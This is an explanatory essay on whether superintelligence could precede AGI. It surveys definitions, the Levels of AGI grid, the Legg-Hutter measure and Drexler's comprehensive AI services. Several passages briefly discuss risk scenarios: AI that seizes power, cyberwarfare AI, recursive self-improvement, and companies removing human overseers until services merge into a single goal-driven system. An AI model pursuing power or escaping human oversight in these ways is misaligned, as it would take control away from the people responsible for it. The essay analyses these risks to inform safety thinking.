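# Can superintelligence arrive before artificial general intelligence?

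## What AGI, superintelligence and agency mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI about as capable as a typical or well-educated person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In most accounts of AI's future, researchers first build a machine that matches people, and later that machine, or one it helped to design, surpasses them. This order may not be necessary, because AI might come to far exceed people in a few fields, and gain the power to transform an economy or cripple a power grid, while no system yet meets the usual definitions of AGI.

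It seems obvious that AGI must come before superintelligence, partly because people tend to picture ability as a single rising line, which has to pass the human level before it can get far above it. An older argument is based on machines designing better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the familiar version of this idea, in which people create AI at roughly the human level, that AI creates something more intelligent, and the process repeats until machines are well past human ability. In this account,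 human-level AI has to exist first because it builds superintelligence.

Müller and Bostrom also built the order into a questionnaire they sent in 2012 and 2013 to some 550 people, mostly AI researchers and theorists. Respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Then, supposing such a machine existed, they estimated how soon afterwards another would greatly surpass every person in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. The form gave respondents no way to answer that the surpassing machine might come first.

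### Definitions from 1965 to 2026

Many later writers borrow Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Müller and Bostrom quote it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture at Gresham College that Bostrom needs to specify "virtually all domains" because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Wilks added that speed is not an adequate criterion either, since very fast calculators have existed for decades.

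The term AGI has a less settled history. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularized it in the early 2000s. Goertzel's definition, quoted in Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)*, required "autonomous self-control" and some self-understanding as well as skill at unfamiliar problems. Sun finds that later definitions focus more on what people can measure, above all performance on human jobs and tests.

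OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition judges systems by paid work and requires autonomy, so a system that did the work superbly but only under close direction would not qualify as AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The standard is one educated person, not the combined knowledge of all educated people, and it excludes physical skill and the economic value of the AI's work. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for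 10% of the score, and an AI that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%.

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. An ASI has to outperform large collectives of experts. The paper illustrates the scale with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do not qualify because each is superhuman in a single domain. A system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would fall between AGI and ASI under these definitions.

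Genewein and colleagues base the terms AGI and ASI on a hypothetical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. AGI and ASI are two points on this scale, so a score that rises smoothly reaches AGI first. But two systems with the same average may have quite different abilities, with one performing fairly evenly across tasks and the other very well on some and badly on others. Genewein and colleagues grant that real systems' capabilities may well be jagged compared with people's, and that progress may be jagged too.

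Some writers set the threshold for AGI so high that they leave little room for superintelligence above it. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, whose 2023 definition appears in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), define it as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Keep the Future Human's online essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above top expert level on essentially every cognitive task, and notes that no human has this type of intelligence. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a short overview by the AI evaluation organization METR, uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects. The higher the threshold for AGI, the more superhuman skills AI is likely to have before reaching it.

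Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy, avoided the problem by defining AI through its effects. In the definition Sun quotes, transformative AI is AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky chose the term to cover even systems "lacking many abilities humans have". The definition doesn't mention breadth, design or likeness to people, so whether transformative AI arrives before AGI is an empirical question that the definition leaves open.

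### The Levels of AGI grid

Most of these definitions combine performance and generality. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates them. It defines performance (depth) as how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth) as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The grid below shows both, with some of the paper's examples and their ratings as of 2023.

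| Level of performance | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | no comparison | calculator software | human crowd work through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
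| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this cell is ASI) |

From the second level up, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent writers. Ratings in the general column are minimums over most tasks, so a Competent AGI performs at the 50th percentile or better on most cognitive tasks and may be superhuman on some. The general levels have a fixed order because they are cumulative, and a system that reaches the 99th percentile on most tasks has also reached the 50th. There is no such fixed order between the narrow and general columns. In 2023 the narrow column had examples at every level, while the general column had none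 above Emerging.

Morris and colleagues call the placement of systems in the grid approximate. For example, they put AlphaGo at the 99th percentile, one row below superhuman, while Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, treat it as superhuman in its domain. The word "most" is a bigger source of uncertainty, because Morris and colleagues decline to state what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect a very high percentage, though probably not 100, because individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. Whether a system counts as general if it excels at some tasks but does badly at a few others may depend entirely on that unstated percentage.

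*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the grid for making generality binary and propose five degrees of it, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. The objection seems fair. A model that surpassed every specialist in mathematics, programming and chemistry, but did little else, would fit poorly in either the "narrow" or the "general" column.

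### Generality, agency and autonomy

Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do or quickly learn. The original ChatGPT was fairly general, though its performance was modest. It could answer questions about contract law, soup or a bug in a program, but it could only produce text.

Agency is the ability to choose and carry out many steps toward a goal in the world. A driverless Waymo taxi has agency because, given an address, it picks lanes, speeds and turns until it gets there. It can only drive, so its agency has hardly any generality. General agency would be the same ability across most kinds of goals.

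Autonomy is how far a system is able, and allowed, to act without a person directing or approving its steps. A programmer can make a coding agent ask for approval before every command, or let the same agent run unattended all night. The agent is equally skilled in both cases but far more autonomous in the second.

Researchers use these terms differently, and some don't clearly separate them. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would seem to include a thermostat. A stricter one from 2023 requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone specifying the behavior in advance. Kasirzadeh and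 Gabriel treat agency as a combination of four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. That suits their purpose of classifying agents for governance. But these properties can grow at different speeds, so it is more useful to keep them separate when asking whether superintelligence could arrive before AGI.

Morris and colleagues take the same view of autonomy and divide it into six levels: no AI, AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert, and a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels but does not force anyone to use them, and the developer of an AGI might choose never to let it act alone. They thought that a strong narrow system could support the "expert" level, where the AI drives the work and a person gives guidance, and cited protein folding as an example. In 2023 they expected that full agents would probably require a general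 system at the 99th percentile. Partial agents came sooner, and by 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could describe how Claude 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, viewed screenshots, moved a cursor and clicked through ordinary software.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether they require autonomy. OpenAI's definition does. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, and conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list in *A Definition of AGI* do not include autonomous agency, but the paper does not state whether performing well in response to prompts is enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes this ambiguity.

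### Four meanings of "superintelligence before AGI"

People who claim that superintelligence could come before AGI may have quite different machines in mind.

The simplest is a superhuman narrow system, AI for one kind of task that beats every person at it. Calling such a system a superintelligence stretches Bostrom's definition, but an archived version of Wikipedia's article on superintelligence allows for superintelligent language translators and engineering assistants, whether or not they are agents that act in the world. Even within one field, it can be unclear whether the word applies, because a system can beat everyone at a task and still be worse than people at parts of it. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a chess position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A person can see that the game is a draw,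 but Stockfish, a program far stronger than any grandmaster, rates White as clearly winning until someone plays the moves out.

Others have in mind a collection of AI services. A service, as the engineer Eric Drexler uses the term, does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. With enough services for tasks such as contracts, circuit design and diagnosis, the collection might outperform people across a wide range of tasks even though no single service is general. Bostrom allows for something similar. The EA Forum's reference entry *Collective superintelligence* gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system.

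Whether a collection of AI services is an AGI or a superintelligence depends on whether the whole collection or each service counts as a system. If the whole collection counts as one system, and it outperforms people at nearly everything, then it also matches them at nearly everything and is already an AGI. If each service counts separately, none of them is an AGI or a general superintelligence. Superintelligence comes first only if someone counts the collection as one system when judging superintelligence but counts each service separately when judging AGI. Genewein and colleagues are consistent on this point, since they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

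An uneven general system is one broad model that is superhuman in some fields and below competent people in others. Hendrycks and colleagues found this profile in the models of 2025, which did well on general knowledge and mathematics but scored close to zero on storing long-term memories. Genewein and colleagues, writing a year later, regard current models as already superhuman in many respects but still not general enough. They infer that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. Although they place AGI before ASI, they take it for granted that a good deal of superhuman ability comes before both.

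Finally, someone may mean a broad system without autonomy, often called tool AI, which answers, predicts or designs on request and leaves choice and action to people. Suppose such a system wrote better proofs, contracts and drug designs than any specialist, did as well in nearly every other field, and did nothing between requests. It would be an ASI by the standard of Morris and colleagues, and therefore well past AGI. It would not be an AGI under OpenAI's definition, which requires autonomy. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require autonomy, so a reader who takes AGI from OpenAI and superintelligence from Bostrom can consistently say that superintelligence arrived first.

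| Could it be a superintelligence that precedes AGI? | If superintelligence means far above people in virtually all fields | If superintelligence means far above people in one field |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman narrow system | No; it lacks the breadth | Yes; AlphaZero and AlphaFold did |
| Collection of services | No, if the same unit counts for both terms | Yes, once one service is superhuman |
| Uneven general system | No; its weak fields rule it out | Yes |
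| Broad system without autonomy | Only if AGI requires autonomy, as it does for OpenAI | Yes |

The answers under the general definition follow almost entirely from the meanings of the words. Anything far above people in virtually all fields is at least equal to them in most fields, so it meets any test of AGI that is based only on ability and requires no more breadth than that. No experiment could show otherwise. A developer might conceivably go straight from a weaker system to one that is both AGI and superintelligent, but under these definitions superintelligence could not arrive first.

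Besides autonomy, the exceptions are borderline cases of the definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues require all ten of their abilities for AGI. They imagine a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and describe it as functionally impaired by a kind of amnesia. If that system far exceeded every person in the other nine abilities, someone might argue that it outperformed people in "virtually all" domains, as Bostrom's definition requires, and so was superintelligent without being AGI. Most people would probably not call it superintelligent, but Bostrom's wording does not clearly exclude it.

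The single-field definition also settles the order, but puts superintelligence first. Even if AGI already exists, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued of the language models of 2023, AlphaZero and AlphaFold were superhuman in their fields before then. A very permissive reading would count even Wilks's calculators as superintelligent, making it trivially true that superintelligence precedes AGI.

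Neither definition helps predict when particular capabilities will arrive, or in what combination. OpenAI's charter expected AI to have broad societal impact before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some strategically relevant kinds of AI can come before or after AGI, and they define several by what the system can do. Pandemic AI could engineer and produce pathogens able to start a pandemic. Cyberwarfare AI could design and carry out complex campaigns against energy grids or financial systems. Recursive AI could conduct the whole cycle of AI research without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. None of these definitions refers to a well-educated adult, and a system could presumably meet the one for cyberwarfare while failing half the tests of visual or auditory skill. Morris and colleagues worry about the order in which a single system gains skills, since one that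 acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous.

Some advanced AI capabilities have already arrived before AGI. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats by systems that they consider not yet general enough to be AGI. These systems have proved a result about the equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and autonomously searched the Linux kernel, where they found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws and drafted patches for them.

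## The view that superintelligence must come after AGI

One argument that AGI must come first does not depend on how the terms are defined. Much of what people hope for or fear from a superintelligence, such as doing the work of a whole research field, involves problems that nobody could list in advance. A system that excels at only one kind of problem would get stuck on the others. If that is right, AI has to become general before it can become really powerful.

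*From AGI to ASI* is probably the best source for this defense, although Genewein and colleagues don't argue directly that AGI must come first. They study what happens after AGI, whenever that arrives, and don't ask whether superintelligence could arrive without it. But their account of superintelligence, and the theory of intelligence behind it, supply most of the argument.

### The standard of a whole organization

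Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to be broad, so AlphaFold and AlphaGo could not become ASIs by getting better at proteins or Go. Even a version of AlphaFold that never made a mistake would not qualify.

To meet this standard, an ASI also has to beat tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, a group about the size of a research field or a large corporation. It should finish the same work perhaps ten times as fast. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because people with better tools perform better, which would keep moving the standard. Without some such limit, the experts could match any ASI by building one of their own and giving it the problem.

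They also considered counting a system as an ASI only once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its performance. They decided against this test, partly because it might set the bar much higher still and partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete. Even a system that needed no help with thinking would need people to steer it toward results they found worthwhile.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

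The formula behind these definitions is almost twenty years old. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the description into a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π (pi) is the agent, which is anything that takes in what has happened so far and picks the next action. It could be a program or a person pushing buttons.
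- μ (mu) is an environment. It responds to the agent's actions and hands out rewards, so it includes the task as well as the setting. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in a given environment.
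- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity cuts the weight in half.
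- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, the sum of its expected rewards across all environments after multiplying each by its weight.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Deep Blue earns little anywhere else, so its total score is very low. Getting better at chess would hardly help, because the reward in each environment is capped at 1, so even perfect play adds at most the weight of chess to the score. Suppose, for illustration, that describing chess takes 1,000 bits and describing a simple guessing game takes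 20. The guessing game then has 2<sup>980</sup> times the weight, and an agent that earned even a tiny fraction of the reward there would add far more to its score than Deep Blue could from chess.

Legg and Hutter accept that a very basic learner would therefore score higher than Deep Blue. The learner they imagine keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next. It repeats the action that has earned the most reward 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

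That ranking is reasonable for measuring generality, which was their aim. But the score is a poor guide to power, since nobody would expect the table-keeping program to accomplish much in the world. They designed the formula to reward breadth, so it can't be evidence that breadth makes a system powerful. Genewein and colleagues do not apply the score literally, and they mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to affect this one.

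Another problem is that nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and Genewein and colleagues think this may matter in practice, even though theorists often ignore it.

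They also say that even AIXI, which gets the highest possible score, may lose on a particular benchmark or small set of benchmarks to a more specialized algorithm, such as a large neural network with ordinary training. AIXI is a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best expected long-term reward. The theory guarantees that AIXI eventually wins only as the set of tasks becomes broader. It therefore leaves open whether a very powerful AI needs breadth, which depends on how varied the tasks are that give a system power.

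### Four paths from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four paths that AI could take after AGI, possibly all at once. Genewein keeps the same four in a November 2026 essay, *What comes after AGI?*

The first path is scaling, which means using more computing power, larger models and more data. They estimate that effective compute, which reflects better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They also warn that brute force alone fails even in chess, and that developers may run out of high-quality text this decade. The second path is a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or training method. This path is the hardest of the four to forecast.

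The third path is coordination among many AGIs, which might form companies or markets. An AGI chief executive could talk to more or less every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. It is unclear how much a group of identical copies would gain from working together, because human groups benefit from their members' different skills. Finally, AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research further.

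The third path gives the clearest reason to expect AGI first. Anyone with one AGI and enough computers can run millions of copies, each able to take on whatever job needs doing. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would together amount to superintelligence, even if no single one was a genius. Copying a specialized system achieves much less. A million copies of AlphaFold would predict a great many protein structures but could not run a drug company.

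The other three paths do not need to start from AGI. Developers were scaling up models and trying new architectures long before anyone thought AGI was close, and Genewein and colleagues say that weak forms of recursive improvement, such as AI-assisted chip design, are arguably at work already. Even the third path might start before AGI. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. In that case, a group could reach AGI, and perhaps go on to superintelligence, without any member being an AGI.

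### Breadth as a source of power

Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They think solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn quickly when a problem is new.

The rules keep changing in a long project. A company that spends ten years developing a drug may begin with the shape of a protein, where AlphaFold is a great help. Then the drug turns out to damage the liver, the trial recruits too few patients, a regulator objects to the statistics, and a factory ships a contaminated batch. Any of these problems could end the project, and nobody knows at the start which ones will occur. To do better than the whole company, an AI would have to handle whichever problems arose, so its results would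 depend more on its weakest necessary skill than on its strongest one.

How much of the work AI must take over depends on the speed required. Suppose the steps of a project must happen one after another, and AI does some of them instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI takes over half of the work, the project finishes only twice as fast. For the project to finish ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least 90% of the work. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that cognitive tasks that still required people would become bottlenecks in the economy, and they expect this to increase the pressure to automate those tasks too.

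Another argument concerns originality. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. They class AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised expert commentators in 2016, as exploratory because people had already invented the game. AlphaFold's discoveries and AI's new mathematical proofs also belong mostly to the first two kinds. The ability to create a new space of ideas may distinguish an ASI from other AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI could come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

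This last argument does little to show that AGI comes first. The median person can't invent general relativity either, so an AGI at the median human level would not need this ability. A system could presumably learn to invent such theories in physics while remaining poor at managing people or judging a legal dispute.

The drug company example is a better argument, but it only shows that the breadth has to exist somewhere in the organization. The company's chemists don't run its factory, and its lawyers don't design its trials. Genewein and colleagues themselves observe that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow or hunt his own food. Organizations are powerful largely because their members can specialize. A company with superhuman AI for chemistry and trial design, and human staff for everything else, might get far ahead of all its rivals without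 any AGI, although the human staff would slow it down and it might never be ten times as fast.

The argument also works only for open-ended projects. A mathematical conjecture doesn't change once it is stated, and a computer can often check the proof, so an AI working on it doesn't need to know how to deal with regulators or factories.

### How much of the order survives

The strongest reply to the claim that AGI comes first is in the same paper, where Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. Besides the feats already described, they list AI systems that produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly the time needed to solve a basic logic problem grows with the problem's size. They also list an AI's proposed proof, written in the language of the proof checker Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis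 conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. On problems like these, AI may already have done more than a large group of experts could have managed in ten years. If so, it has met the ASI standard for difficulty on some problems before meeting the AGI standard for breadth.

Genewein and colleagues also think that, if AI progress keeps accelerating, it may be more accurate to expect a series of transformative changes than a single step when AGI arrives. They are writing mainly about the years after AGI, but another part of the paper extends the point to the years before it. If AI never got any better, but the computing cost of a given piece of AI work fell fourfold a year, a rate they consider conservative, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford the kind of work that produced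 the recent proofs. This change, which they call "Cognitive Industrialization" and expect to affect jobs, education and politics, would not require AGI.

AGI means reaching the median human level on most cognitive tasks, so its date depends on when the slower skills catch up and is a poor guide to how far ahead the best ones will be by then. General superintelligence requires nearly all of those skills to rise much further, so it must come later than AGI or, at the earliest, at the same time. But this order only constrains the weakest skills. Many others would already be superhuman when AGI arrived, so AGI would come too late to serve as a warning of them.

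The gap between AGI and superintelligence could also be short. Genewein and colleagues think progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level, because several separate obstacles would all have to be insurmountable. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI into weak superintelligence.

People might not agree on when AI reaches AGI or superintelligence. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Superintelligence may be even harder to recognize. Researchers can test whether a program is superhuman at chess, but Genewein and colleagues know of no practical benchmark for general superhuman ability, and comparing an AI with thousands of experts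 over ten years would be impractical.

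## The view that superhuman AI services come first

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes developers building superhuman systems for one task after another, until the collection can do nearly anything people ask of it. Nobody has to build a general-purpose agent along the way. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). AI might become broad in the same way as a drug company, which relies on many specialists, none of whom could run the company alone. Drexler developed the model at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, largely in response to the idea that a superintelligence would be a single machine with goals of its own.

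Drexler's use of "AGI" differs from most of the definitions above. He usually writes about AGI agents, meaning single systems that can rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals in the world. He accepts that a complete collection of services would itself amount to "general artificial intelligence", so he claims only that superhuman ability can come before general agents.

### Bounded tasks and the translation example

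Drexler's main example of a bounded service is translation. The system takes in a text, produces a translation, and then the job is over. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, imagines a superhuman version that handles hundreds of languages and difficult multilingual puns better than any human translator. It would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

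Translating well takes wide knowledge. A system needs some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, and some psychology and history to translate a novel. Drexler argues that this knowledge can make the system better at translation without giving it any other task. If developers select for quality and efficiency, he argues, the winning system will spend all its computing power on translation, leaving none for planning world domination. The training examples, scoring and resource limits keep the system on task, so developers don't need to write a formal definition of translation.

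He had some evidence from Google, where researchers in 2016 trained one network to translate between twelve pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), no more than their model for a single pair, yet it did nearly as well as the best single-pair models. The network represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they were in. It had apparently learned something about meaning in general, although it could only translate.

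Drexler left open how many other tasks are like this. He thought broad knowledge would be harmless in a system that drives cars or plans a city's transport, but could be enormously dangerous in an autonomous company that maximized profit without limits. Some of the services he describes are also agents, such as one that drives a car, but each does one kind of job.

### Learning and competence

Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by what a machine can do. Drexler objects that the word "intelligence" covers both the ability to learn and the ability to do things. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she can't do much yet, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a brain injury stopped the expert from forming new memories, he might still solve problems brilliantly, and people would still consider him intelligent.

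Learning and competence normally go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a system and then release a fixed version to do the work. In reinforcement learning, rewards shape a system's behavior during training, but the finished system works without them. Developers can also pool experience in a way that people can't. A fleet of self-driving cars can send records of millions of miles a day to a development center, which can train a better driver on them for every car to download.

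This affects what counts as arriving first. A system that couldn't store long-term memories would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test for AGI. In Drexler's model, it could still provide superhuman services for years, because a separate process would do the learning and send out updates. It would also be easier to test than a system that kept changing, since people would use the same version that had passed the tests.

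### Research tools that improve AI

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines. Drexler describes a similar feedback loop that doesn't need such a machine. He argues that if advances in AI allow it to take over any human task bit by bit, it can also take over the parts of AI research that people still do, and each step makes the next one faster.

AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of them requires the ability to do everything. By 2017 programs were finding better network designs and training methods, although people still had to define the range of options to search. Drexler expected research to depend on this kind of human insight for some time, but he thought even narrow automation could help people test their ideas much faster.

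In Drexler's account, one AI tool helps to produce a better version of another, much as members of a research community use each other's results, and no single system improves itself. He also argues that a self-improving machine would have to become good at building AI before it could become good at seizing power. Its developers would have weaker versions of that skill first and could use them for ordinary product development. Putting the whole process inside an autonomous agent would take extra work, and he could not see what anyone would gain from it.

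He thinks people can supervise this process without slowing it down much. Basic research produces better algorithms, which don't act on the world by themselves, so the research can run quickly with little human involvement. Applications need more guidance, but developers have to provide that anyway to build what their customers asked for.

### Services that build new services

A fixed set of services would get stuck on any problem nobody had planned for, such as the liver damage in the drug company's trial. Drexler answers that one of the services develops new services. He regards general intelligence as the ability to acquire new abilities, and he sees no reason why the system that creates an ability must also use it.

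Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will react badly to a new drug, and no existing service does this. One service could interpret the request and ask the doctors what they need. Others could suggest designs, train several candidates and look for ways to make them fail, and another could monitor the chosen predictor after its release. The predictor would do only this task, and none of the systems that built it could treat a patient. Drexler concludes that developers could supply superhuman systems for any of "a fully general range of tasks" without a general agent.

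Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a floor, where each point is a possible task and similar tasks lie close together. A request goes to the tile that covers it. If it falls into a gap, it goes to a larger, slower tile underneath, which is a service that trains new services, so the first request of a new kind takes more resources and time. Neural networks already represent words, pictures and products as lists of numbers, with similar things close together. Drexler mentions a search algorithm that could find the 100 nearest neighbors among more than ten million such lists within milliseconds. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to match products to shoppers.

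He favors many services over one big system mostly because of the advantages of dividing labor. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, and a company would gain little by merging the two jobs. A single system that did both would need much the same divisions, but they would be harder to inspect. He adds that labor tends to divide even within one network. Another Google translation system contained thousands of small subnetworks and sent each fragment of a sentence to only a few of them. During training, the subnetworks specialized on their own in different features of grammar and meaning.

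### How strong the claim about order is

Drexler writes in one heading that "General, SI-level capabilities can precede AGI agents", where "SI-level" means superintelligent-level. In another, he writes that broad services at this level "will (or readily could)" come before agents at the same level. "Will" is a forecast, while "readily could" only describes an option that developers might not take. Drexler intends both, since he offers the model as a description of how companies develop AI and also as advice to continue in the same way. In his afterword he commits to the forecast, calling it "a robust conclusion" that people should expect increasingly general superhuman services first, whatever they expect of agents eventually.

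He thinks someone will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. Many people want to build one, and anyone with services that can build advanced AI could presumably use them to do it. He also sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The order therefore matters to him, because if the services come first, people will already have superhuman help with security and planning when they have to deal with a dangerous agent.

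### The objections of Ngo and Alexander

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He is broadly sympathetic to the claim that superhuman services will come first, and finds it plausible that services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system is superhuman at nearly everything. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

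Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also doubts that complex work divides neatly into parts. For example, while writing his comments he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

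Ngo accepts that a general system may well have parts, but he disputes that people can choose or even understand those parts without losing to developers who use training to find the best arrangement. If having parts were enough, he points out, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service. Drexler's example of a translation network with specialized subnetworks doesn't answer this objection. It shows that dividing the work is efficient, but the divisions arose in training and were not tasks a manager would have thought to assign.

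Someone also has to combine the services, which means noticing that the drug trial has gone wrong, deciding what help it needs and following the problem for months. Ngo argues that an AI overseer doing this would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning and the ability to carry out very long tasks, which makes it look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about how well the divided version could compete, which only experience with real systems can settle.

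People could oversee the services themselves, but Ngo expects companies to remove them once they no longer improve on the AI's advice. A chief executive who does nothing but approve plans that are already good adds delay. The services might then merge into one system with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

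Alexander finds the model persuasive in many ways. He observes that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as three machines. But one of his three doubts is about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense from thousands of other subjects. By Alexander's account, Drexler agrees that such work may require new kinds of AI with a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to learn on the fly. Drexler would still call the result a service, and denies that it has to be an agent.

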